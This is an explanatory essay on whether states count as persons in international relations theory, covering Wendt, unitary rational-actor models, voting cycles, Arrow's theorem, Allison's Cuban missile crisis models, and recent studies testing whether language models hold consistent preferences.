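# Whether states are persons in international relations theory

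## What it means to call a state a person

International relations is the academic study of how states deal with one another through war, alliance, law and trade. Its scholars talk about states much as everyone talks about people, saying that states want things, believe things, fear each other and make choices. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, illustrates this traditional way of talking with the sentence "France allied with Britain because it feared Germany." Newspapers print similar sentences every day, such as "Russia fears encirclement."

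On its face, that sentence attributes a state of mind to one thing, Russia. But Russia has well over a hundred million inhabitants, many of whom presumably never think about encirclement. A speaker might mean that the president and a few advisers are afraid, that the general staff plans for a ring of hostile neighbours whether or not any officer feels afraid, or that Russian policy, under successive governments, has followed the course one would expect of a frightened person. If a calm president succeeded a nervous one while the plans and the policy stayed the same, it would be unclear who or what was still afraid. Alexander Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, raises the related question of whether the fear that scholars attribute to states is really fear if it involves only calculation and no feeling.

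Fear is only one of the human traits that people attribute to states. Wendt (1999), in *Social Theory of International Politics*, collects examples from the Gulf War of 1991: the United States had "security interests", "believed" that Iraq's conquest of Kuwait threatened them, and "attacked". He defines a state as an organisation that is sovereign and holds a monopoly on legitimate organised violence over a society in a territory, not simply as the land or the population. Scholars of nearly every school personify this organisation. They disagree about which human properties it has and how much it matters compared with companies or campaign groups, but they rarely question whether it makes sense to talk this way. The idea that a corporate body has a "personality" is medieval, and Wendt notes that applying it to states became routine in the West only in the eighteenth century and is still not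 routine everywhere.

### Kinds of person

The word "person" covers several statuses that are easy to confuse. Wendt separates three. A psychological person has certain mental attributes, such as beliefs and aims. A legal person has rights and obligations in a community of law. A moral person is accountable for its actions under a moral code. In modern societies an infant is a legal person but not yet a psychological or moral one. Women have always been psychological persons, though for much of history many societies denied them legal or moral standing. Wendt also allows that a corporation can be a moral person even if it has no psychology.

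Russia is a legal person, since it signs treaties and other governments hold it to them. But "Russia fears encirclement" is a claim about psychology, and the treaties don't establish whether it is true.

Wendt also distinguishes between two ways in which something can be made a person. Inner constitution depends on a thing's own structure, such as the biological and cognitive equipment that healthy adult humans have and cats and dogs lack. Social constitution depends on recognition by others. The two often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Courts in medieval Europe tried animals for crimes, with juries and punishments, and so recognized them as persons even though the animals could understand nothing of the proceedings. Women and members of despised races had every inner capacity for personhood but were not recognized as persons. Recognition has real effects, because people receive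 the treatment due to a person only if their society counts them as one.

For states, Wendt illustrates the split with two kinds of sovereignty. Internal sovereignty, as his 2004 article uses the term, is actual political control over a territory; external sovereignty is recognition as a member of the society of states. He described Taiwan as having clear control without recognition, and Somalia as having recognition without control. An older case in his book shows why recognition can matter. When the Aztec and Spanish states met in 1519, each was independent of any higher authority, but Spain did not accept the Aztecs' independence as a right and considered them a legitimate target for conquest.

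Taiwan and Somalia show that a state can have either internal capacity or external recognition without the other. They do not show that Taiwan is a psychological person, because control of a territory is a political fact, and a government can have it whether or not the state has anything like a mind.

Wendt holds that legal and moral personhood rest entirely on recognition. A society may impose inner tests for them, such as an age of responsibility, but it decides what the tests are. Some theorists hold that social relations alone make psychological persons. Wendt accepts that society helps make them but rejects the stronger claim, citing the animal trials. If recognition were sufficient, the animals tried would have been persons in every sense, and plainly they were not. He therefore narrows the question to whether states are psychological persons by inner constitution. This is the harder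 question, because hardly anyone disputes that states are persons in the sense that we treat them as persons.

### The as-if view and its rival

There are two basic views of what it means to call a state a person. On the as-if view, states only behave as if they were persons, and we could in principle replace talk of what they want and fear with talk of individuals. Realism about state persons is the view that state persons exist and are more than a convenient way of speaking.

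In Wendt's experience, most scholars of international relations retreat to the as-if view when pressed, and he can point to well-known names. He quotes Robert Gilpin's concession in *The richness of the tradition of political realism* (1984) that "the state does not really exist". Stephen Krasner reduced the American state to the top decision-makers in the White House and the State Department.

The view that states are only figuratively persons is appealing because nobody has ever observed a state. We can observe ministers, soldiers, customs posts and flags, and at most a government, meaning the people who hold office at a given time. The view draws on physicalism, the doctrine that reality consists ultimately of physical stuff. If minds depend on brains, and a state has no brain besides those of its members, then a state's fear seems to be a figure of speech for something in its members'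 heads. Wendt rejects this conclusion but grants that the intuition is very strong and that the burden of proof seems to lie on his side.

Scholars mean different things when they say that states act "as if" they were persons. A reductionist claims that "Russia fears encirclement" stands for a set of facts about individual Russians that could in principle be written out. An instrumentalist claims only that the concept is a good tool. *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism* notes that scholars often defend personification in the style of the economist Milton Friedman, who judged a theory by its predictions and accepted unrealistic assumptions. On that defence, treating states as persons is justified if it yields hypotheses that the evidence supports. The instrumentalist's position is easier to hold because it doesn't require translating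 claims about states into claims about individuals, but it explains less about why the tool works.

If state persons are fictions, their usefulness needs explaining. Wendt takes the rival view that treating states as persons is useful because states are real intentional agents, meaning that they act in pursuit of goals.

For a long time, little was written about the assumption that states are persons, though it is basic to the field. Arnold Wolfers published an essay in 1959, "The Actors in International Politics", and Wendt knew of no other sustained modern treatment for decades afterwards. He suspects that theorists neglected the assumption partly because a theory of the states system can hardly begin without it, so they took it for granted and moved on.

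### Anarchy and the two realisms

Gilpin's remark can puzzle a newcomer, because Gilpin was a realist. He was a political realist, which is a different matter.

Political realism explains world politics by power and security among states. It starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them, rather than chaos. A government whose neighbour breaks a treaty cannot turn to a court that can send bailiffs, as a citizen can when a business partner breaks a contract, so it must rely on its own strength, on allies or on the neighbour's interest in keeping its word. Jackson and Sørensen, in *Realism*, list the school's basic assumptions as a pessimistic view of human nature, a belief that international relations necessarily involve conflict and that war ultimately resolves it, a high regard for national security and state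 survival, and a basic scepticism that international politics can progress as domestic politics has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* distinguishes the classical realism of Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr, who left room for moral judgement and valued prudence, from an extreme form of realism in which reason of state justifies anything.

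Political realism is a theory of how states behave, and it does not require a view about whether they are real persons. Realism about state persons is a theory of what states are. Gilpin accepted political realism but denied that states are real persons. Wendt thinks that states really are agents, but as a constructivist he explains international politics largely by shared ideas and identities and not by material power alone. He compares the states system to the solar system. Scholars can study the states system without accepting political realism, which is one of several candidate explanations of it, as the Ptolemaic theory was of the planets.

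### What depends on the answer

If the as-if view is right in its reductionist form, whatever is true in a sentence about Russia's fears can be restated, at greater length, in terms of what particular Russians believe and do. Scholars could switch to the longer version and lose nothing except convenience. Wendt points out that this would even be an improvement, since the longer version describes what actually exists. But if state persons do not reduce to their members, no such restatement is possible, and scholars who gave up the concept would lose knowledge about world politics.

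The dispute affects where people look for an explanation when a prediction fails, though it can look idle because hardly anyone attempts the longer version in practice. A reductionist who wrongly expected Russia to back down will look for officials whose beliefs or incentives differed from those the model assumed. Someone who thinks the state is an agent in its own right may also look at rules and collective beliefs that outlast any set of officials.

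It is less clear who is responsible when a state attacks its neighbour. In *The International Actors*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel warns against ascribing responsibility to states when human policymakers took the decisions. Norman Angell had attacked the analogy between states and people before the First World War, in a chapter called *The State as a Person*. He argued that aggression against a state does not correspond to aggression against an individual, and that modern conditions were breaking down whatever single personality states once had. Wendt, by contrast, thinks that if we are to have states at all, it is better that they take the form of persons, because this helps to make them politically accountable.

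One can accept much of both positions. Since moral personhood comes from recognition, a court or a peace conference can hold a state liable and make it pay even if the state has no psychology. On the as-if view, however, it is doubtful whether any blame remains for the state itself once each official has received their due share.

Calling a state a person can also excuse its conduct. Dunne and Schmidt (2014) write that proponents of *raison d'état*, or reason of state, often apply one moral standard to citizens at home and another to the state in its dealings abroad. Dunne and Schmidt add that the state is itself a moral force, because an ethical community at home depends on its existence.

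Claims of this sort worry liberals, meaning people who hold that individuals are the ultimate bearers of rights and responsibilities. The as-if view gives liberalism a convenient foundation, because if only individuals are real, only they can hold rights. Wendt does not want to overturn the liberal principle, and he names fascism, genocide and war as possible consequences of claims made on behalf of state persons. But he argues that if states are real agents, liberals can no longer rest their case on metaphysics and will have to defend it on other grounds. This seems right, and less alarming than it sounds, since showing that something exists and has aims does not show that it has rights, let alone rights that outweigh anyone else's.

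*The state as moral person in International Relations (2026)*, a conference paper, discusses Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century jurist who argued for the freedom and independence of states on the ground that they are persons. The paper contends that this ground tied his argument to a liberal picture of the human individual, so his interlocutors could easily turn it into a justification of liberal imperialism. It proposes a constructivist account of the state that does not depend on personhood, as an alternative to treating the state as an irreducible whole.

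### AI systems as actors, and AI-run states

The standard model of a rational actor has never required the actor to be human. Wendt observes that it applies to animals and machines, and that it grew out of an analogy with machines. He doubted that a machine would ever feel anything, but the model does not require feelings. Writers on AI have since applied models built for personified states to AI systems, including to the possibility of war between AI and humanity.

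An AI system that is itself an actor should be distinguished from an AI-run state. In the first case, the theorist attributes aims, beliefs and choices to the system, as others attribute them to Russia. The system need not have territory, citizens or legal standing. In an AI-run state, which is so far hypothetical, AI systems would make the main decisions on policy and force, whoever formally held office. The state would still have a population, a territory, an army or police and, very likely, its old seat at the United Nations. Other governments might continue to recognise it as the same legal person even though its internal makeup had changed a great deal.

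An AI-run state would also be a problem for the usual as-if view. Reductionists promise to replace talk of the state with talk of individual human beings, but in this case human beings would not be making the decisions. Reductionists would also have to say whether the AI systems believe and want things or only behave as if they did. Even that would not settle whether the state itself does, because a state could act as a unit through many narrow programs, none of which was an agent, and a single AI system could be an agent without governing anything.

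## How political realists and rationalists model the state as one rational actor

Most theories that treat the state as a person give it only a few of a person's properties. The usual minimum is the unitary rational actor, a model of the state as one decision-maker that has stable, consistent preferences and picks the best available option. Versions of it are used by both political realists and rationalists, scholars who explain politics by the calculated choices of actors, often with tools from economics. Game Theory 101's *To model war, we first need to make assumptions…*, an online lesson, explains that "unitary" excludes conflicts of interest between leaders and their citizens. Such conflicts exist, but on this view they add to problems that would arise even between states with no internal divisions. The model also doesn't specify the national interest, so the state can be as benevolent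 as the theorist chooses.

### What the model requires

A rational actor must keep the same identity over time. Its preferences can be stable only if the actor that makes a threat in March is the same one that carries it out in June. A state's identity must therefore survive elections and deaths in office. The classical realist Hans Morgenthau thought there was historical evidence for this. In *A Realist Theory of International Politics*, he writes of an "astounding continuity" that makes American, British or Russian foreign policy look consistent, whatever the motives and moral qualities of successive statesmen.

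A state modeled as a rational actor also needs beliefs about the world, and these can be false. In formal versions of the model, they are probabilities, such as how likely the army is to win or an ally is to stay out. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) includes among these beliefs a state's estimates of what other states want and of how each side's moves will affect the other's.

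A rational actor's preferences must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the actor prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that an actor that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Suppose a government would rather annex a province than trade with it, rather trade with it than leave it alone, and rather leave it alone than annex it. The government has no best option, because it prefers another option to whichever one it picks. If preferences over a list of outcomes are complete and transitive, an analyst can give each outcome a number, its utility, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

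Finally, the actor chooses the option with the highest expected utility. It calculates this for each option by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

Suppose a state could seize a prize worth 100 by going to war. Defeat brings nothing, and the state loses 30 by fighting, whoever wins. The status quo is worth 40. If the chance of winning is 0.6, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30, so the state keeps the peace. If the chance rises to 0.8, war is worth 50, so the state attacks. War and peace are worth the same when the chance is 0.7.

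This calculation requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because when outcomes are uncertain, the distances between their values also matter. If the value of the status quo rises from 40 to 60, the ranking stays the same, with victory still best and defeat still worst, but the state now stays at peace even at 0.8.

The example also shows how little one can infer from a decision alone. An attack is equally consistent with a state that put its chances of winning at 0.8 and with one that put them at 0.6 but expected the war to cost only 15. Without independent evidence for the numbers, an analyst can make almost any decision look rational afterwards.

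### Statesmen and firms

Morgenthau imagines himself as a statesman facing a certain problem, asks which rational alternatives are open and which of them this statesman is likely to choose, and then compares the answer with what happened. He assumes that statesmen think in terms of "interest defined as power", and he does not calculate utilities. The person in this version is a human being, and the state acts as one because different people in the same office, facing the same problem, will reason in much the same way.

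Morgenthau knew that statesmen often don't act rationally. Personality, prejudice and the need to win over a democratic public all deflect policy. He compares actual politics to a photograph and his theory to a painted portrait, which leaves out much of what the eye can see in order to show the essence of the sitter. But he also holds that a rational foreign policy is a good one, which makes the theory hard to test, because when a statesman departs from it, one can blame either the theory or the statesman. Cristol (2009), in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau*, adds that the principle behind this emphasis on rationality is perhaps the one that differs most from Morgenthau's other work.

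Kenneth Waltz relied much less on anyone's reasoning in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he modelled states on the firms of microeconomics. *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) explains that economists assume people maximise profit, and that the market eliminates those who don't. In Waltz's own theory, anarchy takes the place of the market. States that follow successful practices tend to rise, and the others copy them or fall behind. As Mearsheimer documents, Waltz said outright that the theory "requires no assumptions of rationality". It does require states that last and want to survive, but any number of them may calculate badly.

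I doubt that the parallel can carry so much.

Market competition shapes firms because they often go bankrupt. Great powers seldom disappear, so the analogy has to rely mostly on imitation, and a government that copies what succeeds must first be able to recognise success. The analogy also assumes that a firm is a single actor. Pepinsky, a political scientist, cites Ronald Coase's challenge to economists in the 1930s to derive the firm instead of taking it as given. If economists have to explain why a group of people acts as one firm, Waltz can't use the analogy to avoid the same question about states.

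Mearsheimer makes a different objection to Waltz, who expects states to form balances of power by arming or allying against any state that grows too strong. If states are often foolish, some will miss the danger or join the aggressor. The other powers failed to balance effectively against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, while Bismarck won three wars, and against Germany in the 1930s. A sensible state among reckless ones also has reason to gather more power than Waltz recommends, and perhaps to start a preventive war, so the world should be more violent than Waltz describes.

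### Leaders and great powers that calculate

In *The War Trap* (1981), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita represents the state by one dominant leader. This makes the state unified by assumption, since its beliefs and preferences are those of one person. The leader starts a war only if war has a higher expected utility than the status quo. *War what is it good for*, an online review of the book, calls the model "parsimonious, wrong, and useful".

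Modeling the state as one rational actor leaves out everyone who might restrain its leader. In *War and Reason*, Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman compared two theories and found that the one that adds domestic political constraints on leaders fits historical events better.

Mearsheimer explicitly assumes that great powers are rational actors. Shadunts (2016), in *The Rational Actor Assumption in Structural Realism*, points out that this is the fifth assumption of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), and that Mearsheimer and Waltz mean different things by "rational". For Mearsheimer, rational states weigh the costs, benefits and chances of each strategy and consider its long-term effects. They still make mistakes, because rivals hide their strength and nobody knows beforehand how an army will perform. He distinguishes such miscalculation from folly, which means ignoring relevant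 information or heeding irrelevant information.

In the example, a state that attacks because it puts its chances at 0.8 when they are really 0.6 chooses rationally but is wrong, while a state that knows they are 0.6 and attacks anyway is reckless. The two wars look identical from outside, so a historian has to find out what officials believed to tell them apart. The question of what the state believed then becomes a question about particular people and their papers.

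In *War and Peace*, Rosecrance objects that states' ambitions sometimes exceed what is rational, and that states sometimes fail to use capabilities they clearly have. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that the rationality assumption is either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, depending on how one reads it. Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato have since defended the assumption at length.

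### Friedman's defence of false assumptions

Scholars of international relations defend personified states by borrowing Milton Friedman's argument that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Friedman (1953) made this argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* to answer critics of economics, who had long complained that nobody is a "lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". He went further in a much-quoted line from *Essays in Positive Economics*, writing that important hypotheses will have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions. His best-known example is the expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by supposing that he works out the angles with formulas. He doesn't, but he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result.

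Scholars disagree about what Friedman's doctrine amounts to. Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman's essay contains ambiguous and inconsistent elements, which readers can combine into several positions. Hoyningen-Huene traces the unrealistic assumptions to Max Weber's ideal types, which are deliberately purified concepts used for comparison with actual cases. On that reading, Friedman's view is close to Morgenthau's, which compares a rational theory of politics to a painted portrait.

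The billiard player is a poor stand-in for a government, however. We have reason to expect near-optimal play from him because he has played thousands of shots and seen at once where each ball went. We lack that reason for a government, which may fight one major war in a generation, against a different enemy each time, and argue for decades about what went wrong.

The models' record is mixed by Friedman's own standard, because they predict tendencies better than particular cases. They predict that a state should be more likely to attack when its odds of winning are better and its expected losses are lower. They also predict that a state that threatens to dominate its region should meet resistance, as Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany eventually did. Waltz conceded that his theory cannot predict particular wars, but held that systems with several great powers are more war-prone than systems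 with two. Yet Mearsheimer observes that Europe had several great powers throughout the century after 1815 and saw only four wars between them. None was nearly as deadly as the two world wars that followed, when Europe still had several great powers.

It is also unclear what would count as failure. Mearsheimer admits that nobody can say precisely how much foolish behaviour either kind of theory should lead us to expect. A critic at Mises Wire raises the same problem against Friedman, asking what predictions are supposed to be accurate enough for if they need only be "accurate enough".

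A systematic test seemed to provide impressive confirmation of Bueno de Mesquita's theory in *The War Trap*. In *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, R. Harrison Wagner argues that the theory does not follow from Bueno de Mesquita's assumptions, and that the version tested is more plausibly a form of a different theory, which Bueno de Mesquita claimed to have discredited. If Wagner is right, the successful predictions do not support the assumption that leaders maximise expected utility.

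The most serious weakness of an as-if model is that we can't tell from the model where it will fail. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives his students Friedman's other example, the leaves on a tree, in *Discussion Questions on Milton Friedman*. We suppose that leaves seek sunlight and can move instantly from branch to branch. This may predict quite well where the foliage is thick in summer. But if someone puts up a screen on the sunny side at noon, the model wrongly predicts that the leaves will have moved by 12:01. Anyone who knows how leaves grow could have predicted this failure, but the as-if assumption replaced that knowledge.

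For states, the corresponding knowledge concerns how governments reach decisions. In Mearsheimer's summary, Barry Posen holds that states follow the logic of power when others seriously threaten them, but that in calmer times the habits of military organisations guide policy instead, with worse results. Jack Snyder expects more foolish policies where a few selfish interest groups dominate politics. Whether or not they are right, both can predict where the rational model should fail because they look inside the state, as Graham Allison also does in his rival models of government.

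### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

Researchers can give a language model, an AI system that generates text, the same choice a thousand times, which nobody can do with a state such as France. They can therefore test the conditions more directly than people who study states can.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Each model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each one. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for noise, and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

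$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here d is the gap between the two averages relative to the combined noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when the averages are equal and rises as the gap widens relative to the noise.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, whereas random answers would form cycles a quarter of the time. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as when the gamble was a party winning a future election and the possible results were its individual candidates winning, so the test involves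 beliefs as well as preferences. The result was much weaker than the one on cycles for open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, where the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

The format accounts for some of the tidiness. A model that always answered "A" out of habit would appear indifferent between all outcomes once the researchers averaged over both orders. One finding is also hard to reconcile with stable preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to: the discount per month is steep at first and then flattens. Such an actor may prefer $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, but a year later take the $1,000 at once rather than wait another month for the $1,500. These reversals are a standard consequence of hyperbolic discounting, though Mazeika and colleagues did not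 test for them.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and confirms the basic result. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. In behavioural experiments, however, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do. A unitary rational actor has to act on its preferences, so this gap limits what one can infer from the result more than a few preference cycles would.

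*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses prices to test whether models are consistent when they judge offers on behalf of a person who has described their tastes. If a model's answers imply that a laptop is worth $900 to that person and a tablet $500, it should rate a laptop at $500 and a tablet at $100 as equally good offers, since each leaves a surplus of $400. The paper finds that the models' judgements are not consistent in this way. This is evidence against using models to judge on a client's behalf, but only indirect evidence against their having consistent preferences of their own.

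*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of inconsistent answers as random noise around one underlying ranking. If that treatment is right, the paper argues, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Every combination of model and dataset violated this rule more than chance would explain (p < 0.01), and the paper proposes several rankings instead of one.

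The rule is stricter than the formula it is meant to test. It holds if all outcomes are equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. For example, three outcomes could have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first two and 5 for the third. The first then beats the second 92% of the time and the second beats the third 58% of the time, but the first beats the third only 65% of the time. A single ranking with uneven noise can therefore break the rule. The violations do show that the errors have a pattern, but that pattern is compatible with a ranking that predicts over 90% of choices.

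Identity over time, or at least across settings, looks like the hardest condition for these systems to meet. Morgenthau could point to different statesmen who pursued much the same policy, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a single model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which it is deployed. The paper sets up the same comparison for 50 outcomes, including money, human lives and the model's own shutdown.

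## When many officials or many AI agents count as one actor

Government officials rank policy options differently, yet the government has to settle on one policy. Theorists who model the state as a unitary rational actor assume that these rankings have somehow become one. This doesn't happen automatically, even when every official is sensible. The simplest illustration is a vote among three sensible ministries.

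### A voting cycle

Suppose a rival is building a missile base nearby, and the cabinet must decide whether to strike the base, blockade it or negotiate.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | strike | blockade | negotiate |
| Treasury | blockade | negotiate | strike |
| Foreign ministry | negotiate | strike | blockade |

Each of these rankings makes sense. The defence ministry prefers more force to less. The Treasury thinks a blockade would be a cheap way to apply pressure, while a strike would start an expensive war. The foreign ministry wants talks, but would rather have one quick strike than a blockade that antagonises neutral countries for months.

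If the cabinet votes on the options in pairs, strike beats blockade by two to one, with the defence and foreign ministries in favour. Blockade beats negotiation by two to one, and negotiation beats strike by two to one. Whichever option the cabinet chooses, two of the three ministries would prefer the same alternative. Each ministry's ranking is transitive but the cabinet's isn't, so the cabinet fails a basic condition for being a rational actor even though nobody in it has made a mistake.

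In practice the cabinet will do something, and the order of the votes may decide what. The option left out of the first vote always wins. If the chair puts strike against blockade and then the winner against negotiation, negotiation wins. Starting with blockade against negotiation leads to a strike, and starting with negotiation against strike leads to a blockade.

Ministers can also vote tactically. Under the first of these agendas, a strike would win the first vote but then lose to negotiation, which the defence minister likes least. He therefore does better to vote for a blockade in the first round, and the blockade then wins both votes. A reader of the minutes would wrongly conclude that he prefers blockades to strikes.

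The order in which officials compare options can matter even when nobody chairs a meeting. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that an organisation's structure affects who compares which options, so the same officials could produce different policies under a different structure. They cite Schilling's study of the 1950 American defence budget, which discussed plans to reorganise the army, navy and air force into commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The navy and the air force were arguing about whether to launch nuclear weapons from sea or land. Under the new plan, that argument would have been internal to the all-out war command, while an argument inside the air force about tactical and strategic aircraft would have become a dispute between commands.

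A better voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of five modest-looking conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings the members hold, and it must always produce a complete and transitive ranking for the group. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two. Finally, no member can be a dictator, whose preferences become the group's no matter what the others want.

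Bueno de Mesquita's early theory of war assumes a single dominant leader, so it drops the requirement that there be no dictator. A cabinet can also avoid cycles if its members' preferences happen to fit together. If the foreign ministry ranked blockade above strike, all three ministries would judge the options on a single scale from mild to forceful, each liking an option less the further it lay from its favourite. Blockade would then beat both alternatives, and the cycle would disappear. Arrow's theorem means that a cabinet without a dictator can't rely on its voting rule alone to make it coherent, though it doesn't show how often real cabinets get stuck in cycles.

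### The discursive dilemma

Majorities can produce inconsistent beliefs as well as inconsistent preferences. Suppose three ministers vote on three statements.

| | The rival is arming | If it is arming, we should strike | We should strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | yes | yes | yes |
| Minister B | yes | no | no |
| Minister C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each minister is consistent. Minister B thinks the rival is arming but doesn't consider this a reason to attack. Minister C would attack a rival that was arming but thinks this one isn't. Yet most ministers accept each premise, and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

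If the ministers held all three votes in one afternoon, someone would probably notice that the results conflict. But a government might approve an intelligence estimate in March and a military doctrine in April, and not consider a strike until June. By then it may have told its allies that it accepts both reasons for a strike, even though most of its ministers oppose the strike itself.

Christian List and Philip Pettit conclude from such cases in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group judging connected questions must sometimes overrule a majority of its members on some point to stay consistent. The cabinet could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, but it would then strike against the wishes of two ministers out of three. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and leave the rival alone, but it would then have to give up one of the premises, although a majority believes each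 of them.

List and Pettit also use this result to argue for the further claim that group agents are real. Even without that claim, a cabinet needs a procedure, or a person with enough authority, to overrule most of its members on a particular question if it is to stay consistent.

### Allison's three models of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy consulted a group of advisers, known as ExCom, some of whom favoured an air strike. He chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. The political scientist Graham Allison explained these events in three ways in his influential book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

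Allison's first model, the rational actor, treats each government as one decision-maker and explains its moves by a goal that would make them sensible. He used it to explain why the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba, why the United States responded with a blockade and why the missiles were withdrawn. He considered five possible Soviet goals and settled on improving the nuclear balance as the main one, though he thought defending Cuba might have been a side effect.

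The second model, organisational process, treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations that follow routines. It better explains details that nobody at the top seems to have planned. For example, Soviet crews built the missile sites in their usual pattern, perhaps for sound engineering reasons but perhaps just out of routine. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the crisis, Kennedy reportedly remarked that there is always somebody who "doesn't get the word".

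In the third model, bureaucratic politics, officials with different aims bargain, and policy is a "resultant" that none of them intended. Its best-known slogan, "Where you stand depends on where you sit", means that an official's view reflects his department's interests. On this model, the blockade resulted from a struggle between advisers who wanted different things.

Many readers concluded that the first model was worse than the others. Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison did not test it fairly, because his version was too simple. His rational actor tends to have one goal, whereas a real government could care about the nuclear balance, Cuba's safety and its own prestige at the same time. The Soviet Union might have sent the missiles mainly to improve the nuclear balance, but still have held back if sending them had clearly damaged the other two goals. Allison's actor also makes one choice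 at one moment, though Kennedy was worried about a reputation for firmness that could last for years. Above all, the model itself contains almost nothing about how the other side will respond.

Bendor and Hammond show what this leaves out by treating the placing of the missiles as a game. If the United States inspects Cuba intensively, the Soviet Union does better to keep its missiles at home. If no missiles are coming, the United States would rather save the cost of intensive inspection. But if it inspects only casually, the Soviet Union wants to send missiles, and then the United States wants to inspect intensively. No pair of fixed choices is stable. In the game's only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds the other cannot exploit. Two perfectly united governments would therefore be unpredictable to each other, and a historian could easily mistake that unpredictability for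 confusion or infighting.

The evidence for the third model is weak even in Allison's own account. Bendor and Hammond find little sign in ExCom of the usual marks of politics, such as coalitions, traded favours or leaks to the press. Kennedy made the decision. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, tried to talk him into an air strike and came away certain that Kennedy was in charge. If the blockade had been an unintended result of bargaining, one would expect Kennedy to have preferred something else, but Allison gives no evidence that he did. The secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, was initially more cautious than many of the officers under him, which does not fit the slogan that where officials stand depends on where they sit.

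Advisers can argue because they have different goals or because they have different beliefs about how to reach the same goal. Allison doesn't separate the two adequately, and Bendor and Hammond think the disagreements in ExCom could have been mainly about what each option would lead to. A president also appoints his senior officials and can dismiss them, so he often doesn't need to bargain with them. He is most likely to have to bargain when they have powerful friends in Congress and he lacks support of his own. Bendor and Hammond cite a study by Kohl that found bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference. The same government may therefore behave like one actor in a nuclear crisis and like several in routine business.

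Routines do not always divide a government either. Allison mostly presents them as obstacles to the president's plans, but Bendor and Hammond ask how the United States could have gathered its intelligence or run a blockade while inventing every procedure on the spot. A good organisation can be more reliable than its parts. The navy's Polaris missile programme had several teams work independently on the same key component. If each of n teams has a probability p of finishing in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 94% for four teams with an even chance each.

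### When bargaining still yields one actor

Even if officials bargain with one another, their government may still behave like a unitary rational actor. Christopher Achen, an American political scientist, argued in a 1989 conference paper that this can happen under suitable conditions. A simple case with the same three ministries shows what those conditions might be.

Suppose we can measure the strength of each ministry's preferences on a common scale. The defence ministry values a strike at 10, a blockade at 6 and negotiation at 0. The Treasury values a blockade at 10, negotiation at 5 and a strike at 0. The foreign ministry values negotiation at 10, a strike at 4 and a blockade at 0. Each ministry ranks the options as it did in the cycle. But if the ministries bargain their way to the option with the highest total, the cabinet has a transitive ranking, with blockade first at 16, negotiation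 second at 15 and strike third at 14. This does not contradict Arrow, because the totals use the strength of preferences, which rankings don't include.

However, each ministry's influence has to stay fixed. If the defence ministry counts double, strike scores 24, ahead of blockade at 22 and negotiation at 15. A cabinet that gives the defence ministry double weight on Monday and normal weight on Tuesday will look like an actor that keeps changing its mind.

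The officials also need to agree on the probabilities. Let wᵢ be the weight of official i, uᵢ(s) the value that this official places on a result s, and p(s) the probability that everyone assigns to that result if the government takes a given option. Then

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(s) = \sum_s p(s)\left[\sum_i w_i\,u_i(s)\right]$$

The left side is the sum of the officials' expected utilities, weighted by their influence. The right side is the expected utility of a single actor whose utility function is the expression in brackets. If the officials hold different beliefs, there is no common p(s), and we can't rewrite the sum this way.

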